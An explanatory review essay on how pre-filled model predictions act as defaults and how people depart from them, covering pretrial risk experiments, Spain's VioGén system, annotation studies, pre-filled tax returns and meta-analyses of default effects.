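# Pre-filled predictions and presumptive defaults: when people depart from an algorithm's answer

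## What does it mean to make a model's prediction the default?

Courts, police forces, hospitals and companies use statistical models to estimate things their staff would otherwise judge alone, such as whether a defendant will return to court or whether a violent man will attack again. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. One way to give that person the model's prediction is to fill it in as the answer beforehand, so that it becomes the decision unless they change it. A prediction used this way is a default. Researchers study how much such defaults influence people's decisions, and whether people are right when they depart from them.

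*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment in which online workers filled in a form about a man under arrest. The form gave his age, race, offence, earlier arrests and convictions, and whether he had missed court before. It asked how likely he was to miss his trial or be arrested again before it, with answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A risk model's prediction was already filled in, so if the model put his chances at about 40%, the 40% bubble was selected. Workers could choose any other answer without giving a reason.

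A worker who leaves the pre-filled 40% unchanged may have weighed the case and reached 40% herself, leaned towards 30% but deferred to the model, or never read the profile. The completed form looks the same in all three cases, which makes it hard to find out what a default does.

### Four arrangements

A model's answer is the default when it stands unless an official changes it. If she does nothing, that answer becomes her decision. In three other arrangements, she still has to decide for herself. She may see a blank form with no model output, a prediction, or a recommendation. A prediction is a model's estimate of a fact or outcome, such as a 40% chance that this defendant misses court. A recommendation is a proposed action, such as "release without money bail".

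*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a similar spectrum, from no algorithmic information, to predictions, to recommendations, to rules that dictate the outcome. A default falls somewhere between a recommendation and a rule, because the person can still decide the outcome, but the model's answer takes effect if she does nothing.

Albright objects that people tend to conflate predictions and recommendations by calling both "algorithms". Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires choosing which action suits each level of risk, and that choice depends on values. One county might recommend cash bail above a 30% risk and its neighbour above 50%, so a defendant with a 40% risk would get opposite recommendations from the same prediction. In Dane County, Wisconsin, this extra step is explicit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the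 risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit.

A default can be a prediction or a recommendation. The dark bubble shows a prediction, while a bail order with "release" already ticked would be a recommendation, which also depends on somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable.

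### Defaults made by a form and defaults made by a rule

An interface can make a model's prediction the default by entering it as a pre-filled answer, which the user can change, in the field where they must respond. A law or an office procedure can also create a presumptive default, under which a decision stands unless an authorised person overrides it. An override is any final decision that differs from the default or the recommendation.

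A pre-filled prediction and a presumptive default can each exist without the other. Green and Chen's form has a pre-filled answer but no rule behind it, so a worker who prefers 60% just clicks on 60%. A court could have a presumptive default with nothing pre-filled. The law could require that low-risk defendants go free unless the judge gives a reason, while the judge writes each order by hand on an empty sheet. (Kentucky made a default by rule for bail in 2011.) The distinction matters because the two make departures harder in different ways. Changing a pre-filled field takes one click, whereas a rule can make the person answer for the change, especially if it includes a justification requirement, under which the system or the court accepts an override only with a stated reason.

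Spain's VioGén, a police system for domestic violence cases, has features of both a pre-filled prediction and a presumptive default. When a woman reports abuse, officers complete a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into one of five risk levels. According to Eticas's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the level automatically triggered protection measures, and officers could raise it but not lower it.

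Some designs are borderline cases of a default. In pre-annotation, a machine suggests a label and a human annotator accepts or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw a sentence giving a company's emissions "according to the AI" and were asked whether the figure was correct. They had to click either way, so strictly speaking no answer would stand if they did nothing. But for some of them "correct" took one click, while "incorrect" also meant finding the right number in a table and typing it in, so the AI's figure was a default in the sense that accepting it took less effort.

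### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Three terms from psychology recur in this research, and writers use all of them more loosely than they should.

Anchoring is the influence of the first number or answer people see on their later judgement. People start from the anchor and usually adjust too little, whether or not the anchor has any predictive value. However, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 1995 experiment by Lawrence and O'Connor in which people moved too far from a statistical forecast that they would have done better to keep.

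Automation bias means following an automated output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The idea comes from research on aviation. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) quotes, covers both acting on a wrong instruction (commission) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission). *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act defines automation bias more broadly, as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. An officer who accepts a correct score without checking it already shows the bias under the Act's wording, but under the first definition she shows it only if the score is wrong and she had the means to know.

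Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) defines it in much this way. Under this definition, a judge who overrides a poor tool is not averse to algorithms, and may be good at her job. A count of her overrides is not enough to tell which is the case, aversion or skill.

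### Measuring departures

The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of decisions identical to the model's output. The override rate is the remaining share, so a match rate of 95% means an override rate of 5%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls the match rate the "agreement fraction". It also lists the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their first decision after seeing the advice. The switch fraction is poorly suited to defaults, because a person with a pre-filled form sees the model's answer before giving her own and so has no first decision to change. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people made an initial decision before seeing the advice, a step that a pre-filled form leaves out.

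Where the right answers are known, errors of review split in two. Undercorrection is leaving a wrong model answer unchanged, and overcorrection is changing one that was right. Beck and colleagues turn them into rates:

undercorrection = wrong answers left unchanged ÷ all wrong answers

overcorrection = right answers changed ÷ all right answers

Say a model labels 100 items and gets 80 right. Anna changes 8 of the 20 wrong labels and 4 of the 80 right ones. Her undercorrection is 12/20, or 60%, and her overcorrection 4/80, or 5%. Ben changes 12 wrong labels and no right ones, which gives him 40% and 0%. Both changed 12 labels, so both have a match rate of 88%, and Ben is plainly the better reviewer. (The formulas count a wrong label as caught once the annotator rejects it. Whether she then supplies the right one is another matter.)

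Calculating these rates requires knowing the correct answers. Beck and colleagues had answers from experts. A court can check predictions only for defendants it releases, since nobody learns whether someone who stayed in jail would have come back for trial.

For answers on a scale there is a finer measure, the weight on advice. It gives the distance a person moves from her own judgement towards the model's, as a share of the whole distance. Let b be the unaided judgement, r the model's answer and p the final answer. Then

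I = (p − b) / (r − b)

Suppose an official would have said 30% unaided, the model's answer is 50%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her own estimate and the model's, so I = 15/20 = 0.75. Her answer is a weighted average, one quarter her own 30% and three quarters the model's 50%. I would be 0 if she had ignored the model, 0.5 if she had weighted it equally with her own view, and 1 if she had adopted its answer. Under the match rate, this case counts as an override, even though she moved most of the way to the model's answer.

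The formula divides by the difference between b and r, so it can give very large values when the two are close together. With b = 48%, r = 50% and p = 55%, for example, I is 3.5, which means little. Green and Chen therefore excluded every case where b and r were less than five percentage points apart.

When a form is pre-filled, nobody can observe what a person would have answered without it, so for b Green and Chen used the average answer of other participants who judged the same case with no model output. This works for group averages because participants were randomly assigned to see the model's output or not, but it can be badly misleading for a single person. Someone who would have said 45% anyway gets the same 0.75 as someone who moved up from 30% because of the model.

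### Why a 95% match rate does not show influence

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the most common argument about defaults, which is that the model must be deciding because officials leave its answer in place 95% of the time. The model may be deciding, but the 95% figure doesn't prove it. Here are two invented offices that use the same model. Each randomly assigns half its cases to a blank form with the model's answer hidden and half to a form with the answer filled in.

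| | Match rate, blank form | Match rate, default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Office B | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

The offices look alike in the default column, and only the decisions made on blank forms show how they differ. In Office A, the staff would have reached nearly all the same decisions without the default, perhaps because most cases are easy. In Office B, the default changed more than a third of the outcomes.

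A little algebra separates two questions that the difference runs together. Call the match rate with the default M, and the match rate without it a. Let c be the share of the remaining cases, those where the person would have disagreed, in which she goes along with the default. If nobody who would have agreed changes her mind on seeing it, then

M = a + (1 − a)c, and so c = (M − a) / (1 − a)

For Office A, c is 0.01/0.06, or about one in six. For Office B, it is 0.35/0.40, or seven in eight. Office A's staff do sometimes defer to the default, but it has few chances to change their answers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes this point in a formal model of judges, in which a judge's responsiveness to the tool is only a lower bound on how often the judge and the tool agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance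 "cannot be inferred" when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice.

VioGén's acceptance rate is hard to interpret because there is no blank-form comparison. Zurita Bayona (2014) reported that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases, and Eticas concluded that they were "delegating their agency" to the system. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) recounts that a New York Times investigation also put acceptance at about 95%, although police training tells officers to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it. Officers may have been delegating, but they and the software worked from the same interview, and in 2021 about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest risk levels, so they would probably have agreed often anyway. If the rule against lowering a score already applied in 2014, officers who thought a score was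 too high could not record their disagreement, and those cases were counted in the 95%.

Eticas has more telling evidence in a report that officers relied more on the automated score as their workload grew during the pandemic. Here at least the workload varied, though the cases may have varied too. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), the criminologist Juan Jose Medina says of how the police use the tool, "We don't have good answers", because nobody has done the studies.

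*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County that randomized whether the judge at a first hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond matched the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and, by the paper's counts, in 69.9% of the 943 where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the match rate by about 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). By the formula above, the judge gave way in roughly one in five cases where the two would otherwise have differed. The assessment was a recommendation on paper, not a default, so the size of its effect is weak evidence about pre-filled forms, but the same method can be used to study them.

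### Influence can help or harm

Even if the comparison exists and shows that the default clearly changes people's answers, we still don't know whether they were right to change them. The official who went from 30% to 45% has a weight on advice of 0.75 whether or not the move made her answer more accurate. Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a missed court date or new arrest and 0 for neither. Her move raised the score from 0.51 to about 0.70 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again, and lowered it from 0.91 to about 0.80 if he did neither.

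*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) shows the same thing in a clinical task. Compared with no computer support, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

Researchers therefore sort cases by whether the person's first decision was right, whether the advice was right, and what she finally decided. They disagree about how to classify some cases, such as when someone starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, she over-relied on the machine. The "appropriateness" view counts only cases where the person and the advice at first disagreed, so it excludes this one, because she would have made the same mistake alone. The second view seems better for studying what a default causes. The undercorrection rate doesn't isolate that effect, because it counts every wrong answer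 left standing, including those the person would have written herself on a blank form. Beck and colleagues found that annotators caught 82% of planted spelling errors but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the labelling rules to notice. Someone who hasn't grasped the rules may well enter a wrong figure even without a suggestion.

A tool can measurably change decisions without making them better or worse overall. In Dane County the judge moved towards the tool by those 5.6 points, but the rate of misclassified defendants stayed the same.

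## Does a pre-filled answer move people more than the same answer merely shown?

A pre-filled form shows the user the model's answer and also enters it for her. In Dane County the judge was only shown the answer, and the match rate still rose by 5.6 points. To measure what entering the answer adds, an experiment needs to compare people who see the prediction beside an empty form with people who see the same prediction already selected. Most experiments on pre-filling instead compare a pre-filled form with a blank one that shows no prediction, so any effect they find may come simply from people seeing the answer.

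Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, where the form with the 40% bubble filled in comes from, has both groups and also a blank form.

### Six ways of presenting the same prediction

Green and Chen first built two models. One estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. They trained it on the records of 47,141 people who faced felony charges in large American counties and whom the courts had released, so the outcomes were known. The other estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and they trained it on 206,913 loans issued by Lending Club, an online lender. Neither model is very accurate. Given one defendant who missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, the pretrial model ranks the first as riskier about two times in three, which is typical of the tools courts use.

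In March 2019, 1,156 online workers judged defendants and 732 judged loans. Each worked through 40 cases in one of six randomly assigned conditions. ("RA" stands for risk assessment, and the scores run from 0 to 1.)

| Condition | What the worker saw | Score, pretrial | Score, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the model's prediction, with no answer selected | 0.774 | 0.802 |
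| Default | The same, with the model's prediction already selected | no figure given | no figure given |
| Update | The profile first; after answering, the prediction and a second chance to answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Explanation | The prediction and the features that raised or lowered it | no figure given | no figure given |
| Feedback | The prediction and, after each answer, what really happened | 0.751 | 0.779 |
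| Model alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Workers earned a flat $2 plus 5 cents times their Brier score on each case, the squared-gap score described in the previous section. Green and Chen chose this rule because workers can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose a worker believes that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. Her expected score is 0.79 if she answers 30%, compared with 0.70 if she exaggerates and answers 0%, and 0.75 if she hedges and answers 50%.

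Little money was at stake, though. A worker who copied the model on all 40 pretrial cases would have earned about six cents more than the average worker in the RA Prediction group.

### No detectable difference in accuracy

Green and Chen found no significant difference in accuracy between Default, which entered the model's answer in advance, and RA Prediction, which only displayed it. People were more accurate with Default than with the blank form. In both settings, the only conditions that differed significantly from RA Prediction were Update, where people were more accurate, and Feedback, where they were less accurate.

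They express each result as a gain, the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that a condition covers:

gain = (score in the condition − Baseline score) / (model's score − Baseline score)

For loan predictions, the gain was 0.045/0.066, or 0.682, with the simple display and 0.821 with Update. In the pretrial setting, the gains were 0.464 and 0.603. Update's lead in raw scores was only about 0.01, although the differences in gain look large.

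Some of Update's advantage appeared before workers saw the prediction. Their first answers to each pretrial case scored 0.772 on average, against 0.750 in Baseline, although both groups had seen only the profile for that case. Green and Chen think the predictions on earlier cases had trained the Update workers. In Feedback, many workers began to make the mistake of answering 0% or 100% after one case, apparently because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no.

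The null result for Default is weaker evidence against an effect of pre-filling than it seems, because accuracy is an insensitive measure of influence. If a model's predictions are right on average, and people's departures from them add no information, then an answer that differs from the prediction by d lowers the expected score by d². Choosing the next bubble, ten points away, lowers the expected score by 0.01. If pre-filling led people to keep the model's answer in an extra 20% of cases, where they would otherwise have picked the neighbouring bubble, the match rate would rise substantially, but the average score would rise by only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The smallest difference from the display that reached significance was 0.008. Pre-filling could therefore have changed many answers without producing a detectable difference in scores.

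The match rate in the Default condition would settle this question, but Green and Chen don't report it. They plot the condition's gain on a chart but don't give its score. As indirect evidence, higher match rates went with higher scores across the conditions, which suggests that a condition with ordinary scores had an ordinary match rate. But this relationship rests on a handful of conditions and is clearly significant only in the pretrial setting. The Feedback group also provides a benchmark for answers that are merely shown, because its workers had received no feedback when they gave their first answers. In the pretrial setting, 42.9% of those first answers matched the model. We don't know what the rate would have been if the model's answer had been pre-filled.

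Pre-filling a prediction may have little more effect than showing it, partly because many people already treat a displayed prediction as a starting point. In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) asked 554 online workers to judge 25 defendants each and showed only some of the workers the model's prediction, without pre-filling it. Many looked at the prediction first and then considered whether to move away from it. Green and Chen later designed the Default condition partly to imitate that habit.

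Showing a prediction without pre-filling it can also change how people respond to risk, not just how they estimate it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 laypeople simulate decisions about pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans. The model's prediction was again shown but not pre-filled. In the loans task, people who saw the prediction became more cautious at every level of risk they perceived, and gave out 8.3% less aid.

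### Poor calibration and unequal departures

A default would do little harm if people kept its good answers and changed its bad ones. Green and Chen tested whether workers gave the model's predictions more weight in cases where those predictions scored better. They ran ten tests, one for each of the five conditions that used the model in each of two settings. Workers relied on the model more when it did better in only one test, Explanation in the loans setting. In three, they relied on it less when it did better, and the other six, including both tests of Default, showed no relationship.

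This test is rather harsh, because the score of a single prediction depends on what the defendant later did, which is partly luck and which no one could have known from a five-line profile. But the workers also failed an easier test. Each saw a different set of 40 cases, so the model did better for some workers than for others. At the end they rated its accuracy, and their ratings did not rise with its actual performance in any condition. In the Default condition for loans, the ratings fell as the model's performance rose, and the more confident workers were less accurate.

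In every condition, Green and Chen found that workers' answers were on average higher than the model's prediction for Black defendants and lower for white defendants. The profiles stated each defendant's race, but the model did not use it. The gap between the average departures for the two groups was 2.3 percentage points with the simple display, 4.1 with Feedback and 0.6 with Update. It was also statistically significant in Default, so pre-filling the answer did not stop workers from adjusting it differently by race.

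A second measure is the weight people gave the model's prediction when it was higher than the unaided average. With the simple display, that weight was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a roughly fourfold difference. In the Default condition, the disparity was not significant. A significant disparity in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the conditions differ, so this is at most weak evidence in favour of pre-filling.

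### How weak was this default?

The participants were laypeople paid by the task, and a judge has training, a reputation and a real defendant in front of her. The default itself was also about as weak as a default can be. In the display condition a worker had to click a bubble whatever she decided. In Default she could skip that click if she agreed with the model, and departing from it took one click, just as before. Green and Chen say that the condition resembles court procedures in which judges must justify an override, but their workers had nothing to justify and nobody to answer to. (Some of Beck and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had to do extra work to reject a figure.)

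The experiment is good evidence that selecting a bubble in advance has little effect on accuracy when changing the selection takes almost no effort. It isn't evidence about what happens when accepting the answer saves real work. Data labelling is a better place to look for that.

### Correcting a machine's labels

Language researchers need large amounts of text in which people have labelled every word, for instance as a noun or a verb. Labelling is slow, so many projects use pre-annotation, in which a program enters labels and people correct them. These labels are true pre-filled answers, and each saves far more than one click. The practice goes back to the Penn Treebank, a large labelled collection of English text. Its makers reported in 1993 that labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels and produced about 50% more errors.

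Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked at what happens when the program is bad. Two annotators labelled 50 sentences by hand. Later they got the same sentences with labels already entered, half from a program that was 96.4% accurate and half from one that was 81.6% accurate. These were the results, as the percentage of words labelled correctly:

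| | By hand | Good program's labels | By hand | Poor program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Annotator 2 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

The weaker annotator gained from pre-filling, especially with the good program. The stronger one lost 2.3 points, or about a dozen words, when correcting the poor program's labels. Fort and Sagot attributed these mistakes to a lapse in concentration because they were so obvious, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder when working by hand. Since the hand labelling always came first, practice may explain some of the weaker annotator's gains, but it can't explain the stronger one's loss, because practice should have helped there too. The comparison covers only two people and 50 sentences, and it tests pre-filled labels against a blank form, not against the same labels shown beside an empty field.

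A larger study, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used five students with months of full-time experience. They analysed the grammar of 360 sentences by stating, for each word, which other word it depends on and how. They produced three analyses of each sentence. For one, a student worked from scratch and a second student reviewed the result. For each of the other two, a student reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

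The first parser, Turbo, agreed with the human-made version on 82.3% of words. When reviewers started from Turbo's own output, they left 89.2% of it as it was. These two figures are the match rates without and with the default, so the formula from the previous section applies:

c = (0.892 − 0.823) / (1 − 0.823) ≈ 0.39

Reviewers accepted the Turbo parser's analysis in roughly two of every five cases where a person starting from scratch would have disagreed with it. For the other parser, the share was about a third. The reviewers were trained and knew the guidelines well. To approve an analysis, they also had to delete a mark at the end of the line, a step that Berzak and colleagues added to prevent accidental approvals.

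The reviewers were mostly wrong to go along with the parsers' answers. A fifth student, who didn't know which version was which, ranked the versions wherever they differed, and placed the human-made version above the Turbo-based one in 61% to 64% of their disagreements. But where the two parsers had given the same answer and a reviewer had approved it, the rankings were close to evenly split on two of the three kinds of label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review only the labels on which several programs agree, and do the rest from scratch.

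This study also tests pre-filling without a display group. In addition, the human-made version used for comparison passed through a reviewer, who may have deferred to the first student in the same way. The 39% is therefore the influence of a parser's answer beyond any influence a colleague's answer has.

Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff's *Pre-annotation Matters* compared three labelling programs for an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their effort to how good the program seemed. Green and Chen's workers, by contrast, couldn't tell how well their model was doing. The difference may come from the tasks, since an annotator who knows the dialect can see that a verb has been labelled a noun, but nobody can tell from a defendant's profile that a 40% prediction is wrong.

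### Language-model labels, shown and highlighted

Those older programs made errors that a trained reader could spot. Language models produce plausible labels for matters of interpretation, where it is much harder to say that a label is wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied such labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using both a blank form and a display group.

Schroeder and colleagues took 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and asked online workers which of 20 themes applied to each, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a line of text under the excerpt listing GPT-4's suggested labels, and a third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. For the fourth group, the suggested labels were highlighted in colour in the list of answers. Schroeder and colleagues call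 these highlighted labels "pre-filled", but don't make clear whether one would have counted if the worker did nothing. It is therefore safest to treat them as something between a shown answer and a pre-filled one.

Five workers labelled each excerpt. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that enough of them also chose.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | Any form of suggestion |
|---|---|---|
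| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Seeing the suggestions at all mattered more than how they were presented. By the usual majority standard, agreement with GPT-4 rose by at least 41 points when its labels were shown, and differed by at most 6 points among the three ways of presenting them. Highlighting may have raised agreement further at the strictest standard, as the 38% comes from the highlighted group. Schroeder and colleagues report that this is significantly more than the 8% with no suggestions, but they don't report a test against plain text, which is the comparison needed here. Highlighting probably saved workers some effort, since they took about 66 seconds per excerpt with highlighted labels and 78 with plain text.

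Majority votes exaggerate shifts in individual workers' choices. If each of five workers had a 45% chance of choosing a given label, a majority would choose it 41% of the time. If each had a 70% chance, a majority would choose it 84% of the time. A 25-point shift among individuals can therefore appear in the table as a 43-point shift.

Even suggestions shown as plain text can seriously affect research results. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels from unassisted workers, its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47. On the same excerpts, it scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. One theme, that people based their decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. It is hard to say whether the assisted labels were worse, because unassisted workers often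 disagreed among themselves and the themes leave room for interpretation. GPT-4 is also old, and a newer model might agree more often with unassisted workers, which would leave less room for its suggestions to shift the labels.

### Tax returns with the wrong figure in them

Some tax authorities pre-fill parts of a return with figures reported by employers and banks. Although no model predicts these figures, the form works the same way as one pre-filled with predictions, and experimenters can deliberately make the figures wrong.

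Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, gave British taxpayers the income and expenses of an imaginary person and asked them to file that person's return. Participants kept the income minus tax and any fines, and they knew the chance of an audit was at most 10%. When the pre-filled figures understated the tax due, compliance and revenue fell significantly. Correct figures helped only a little. A conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, *Do behavioral prompts in pre-populated tax forms affect compliance?*, describes the increase in revenue over a blank form as modest but significant.

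Other experiments also found that correct pre-filled figures improve compliance. Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, found that correct pre-filling made people more honest, and Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues (2021), in *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns*, found less evasion when deductions were pre-filled than when the form was blank. *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* found that compliance was highest on returns with correct figures, followed by those with blank fields, those with figures that overstated the tax, and those with figures that understated it. Asking people to confirm each figure raised compliance only when the figures were too high.

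If people simply kept whatever was in the box, confirmation should have helped whether the figure was too low or too high. The difference suggests that many who left a low figure alone had noticed the error. They had the right numbers in front of them and gained money from the mistake. The tax experiments are therefore convincing evidence that a wrong pre-filled answer can be worse than a blank field, but weak evidence about officials, who have no such reason to let an error stand. Because the experiments compare pre-filling with a blank return, they also can't separate the effect of pre-filling an answer from the effect of showing it.

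Pre-filling may also affect the empty fields. Fonseca and Grimshaw cite a study of Finland, which introduced pre-filled tax returns for some people between 1995 and 2004. Those people became more likely to report the items that were filled in and less likely to claim deductions that weren't. Fort and Sagot mention a similar problem in labelling the names of people and places, where annotators overlooked names that the program had missed. A match rate computed only on the pre-filled fields would not include these omissions.

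### Does it matter how many cases carry a recommendation?

All these experiments measure a person's tendency to go along with a model as if it were fixed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that the tendency may depend on the experiment's design. A judge who sees recommendations in only half her cases may largely ignore them, because she wants to treat all defendants by the same method. If she saw one in every case, she might make them part of her routine.

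In the paper's simplest model, the judge's responsiveness, which is the chance that she gives way when she and the tool disagree, is

responsiveness = b + a × (share of her past cases that carried a recommendation)

If b = 0.2 and a = 0.4, the judge's responsiveness is 0.6 when every case carries a recommendation and 0.4 when a trial randomly gives recommendations to half her cases. If she would disagree with the tool in 30 of every 100 cases, always by being more lenient, the tool changes 18 decisions per 100 when every case carries a recommendation, but the trial's estimate is 12 per 100. The trial understates what the tool would do as a general policy, even though it is properly randomised.

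The error can also go the other way. Perhaps a judge can act on only so many warnings, and heeds each one less as their number grows. Suppose her responsiveness is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of her cases that carry a high-risk warning, and the tool gives such a warning in half the cases where it is used. There would then be 12 changed decisions per 100 in the trial, but only 9 under the full policy.

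Either way, the trial breaks a standard assumption of such experiments, that the treatment of one case doesn't affect the decision in another. The Dane County researchers checked for such effects and found none, but their test reshuffled the order of the cases and kept the share with a recommendation at one half, so it could hardly detect an effect of the share itself. In the paper's rerun of the Dane County data with simulated judges who follow the first formula, the estimated effect of the tool changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges were built to respond to exposure, so this result shows how large the error could be if real judges do the same, which we don't yet know.

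The problem affects some experiments in this section more than others. Green and Chen kept each worker in one condition for all 40 cases, and Schroeder and colleagues did the same with their annotators, so people with suggestions had them every time. Berzak's students switched from sentence to sentence between working from scratch and reviewing. In an office where every sentence arrives with a parser's analysis, reviewers might accept it more often than the 39% suggests, or less often if they learned what mistakes it makes. The two invented offices in the previous section would have the same weakness, because they hid the default in a random half of their cases. They could avoid it by giving some officials the default in every case and others in none, but that takes a fair number of officials, and the Dane County trial had one judge.

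## Why would people keep an answer that they are free to change?

Berzak's students could change any label the parser had entered, but they kept it in about two of every five cases where someone working from scratch would have disagreed. Four possible explanations are effort, implied advice, anchoring and changed stakes, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, making corrections easier would not help an official who keeps an answer because she fears being blamed for changing it.

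The simplest explanation is effort, since changing an answer takes clicks, typing and often a lot of thought. If effort is the reason, people should keep fewer answers when keeping and changing take equal work, regardless of who supplied the answer or the consequences of a mistake. A designer can easily equalise the clicks by making everyone type an answer, but equalising the thinking is harder, because a student who wants to check a parser's answer still has to analyse the sentence.

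Implied advice means that people read the default as the view of whoever set it. An official may reason that her department wouldn't enter 40% unless 40% was usually about right. If she is right, keeping the answer is sensible. If she learned that the number had been drawn at random, this effect should disappear, even though the form would look the same and the answer would take the same work to change.

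Anchoring could keep people close to a default even when they know it is arbitrary, because people adjust too little even from numbers they know to be arbitrary. If so, final answers should fall between the person's own judgement and the default, and the effect should disappear when people commit to an answer before seeing the model's. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models how people use AI advice, and so gives the anchor weight only when the person sees the AI's recommendation first. The order test isn't conclusive, though, because people who have already written down an answer may not want to back down from it.

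If a default changes the stakes, an error made against it has worse consequences for the person than the same error made with it. A judge who releases a defendant against a "jail" recommendation is in more trouble if the defendant absconds than a judge who made the same mistake by following the tool. If this is why judges comply, it should matter who can find out what the tool recommended, because a judge has nothing to fear from rejecting a recommendation that nobody else will ever see.

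Green and Chen's null result for pre-filling is unsurprising under all four explanations, because their pre-filled form and plain display differed by only one click.

### Defaults outside AI

Most research on defaults concerns choices such as organ donation, pensions and purchases. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants in total. Each compared an opt-out default, where people are in unless they decline, with an opt-in default, where they are out unless they sign up. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher under opt-out (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average gap was 27 percentage points.

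The 27-point gap is between two opposite defaults, so it overstates the effect of one default compared with a blank form. Suppose half of people would sign up if they had to choose, and the two defaults shift uptake by equal amounts in opposite directions. Uptake would then be 63.5% under opt-out and 36.5% under opt-in, so each default would move only 13.5% of people.

The effects also varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default significantly reduced uptake of the option it favoured. About 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Effects were larger for consumer choices and probably smaller for environmental choices.

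To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger three mechanisms: endorsement (implied advice, in the terms used here), ease (effort) and endowment. Endowment is the sense that one already has the default, so giving it up feels like a loss. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect 0.32 larger. Designs that triggered endowment had effects 0.31 larger, though this result weakened in a stricter analysis. Ease made no detectable difference.

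Effort may still matter, because the ratings are the coders' guesses about what participants were thinking, and few of the studies made opting out difficult. Real institutions sometimes do. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but it classifies them under effort from the start, so the classification can't show why they work.

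Time matters too. In four experiments and a pooled analysis that added four pilots, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults favouring an action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. This fits the effort of thinking better than the effort of clicking, but hurried people might also lean more on implied advice or stop adjusting sooner from an anchor. (Pathologists under time pressure come up in a later section.)

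### Has publication bias inflated these figures?

Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.43, based on 447 effects. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to account for positive results being published more often, and the average fell to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43. The evidence in that category was about equally compatible with an average effect and with none.

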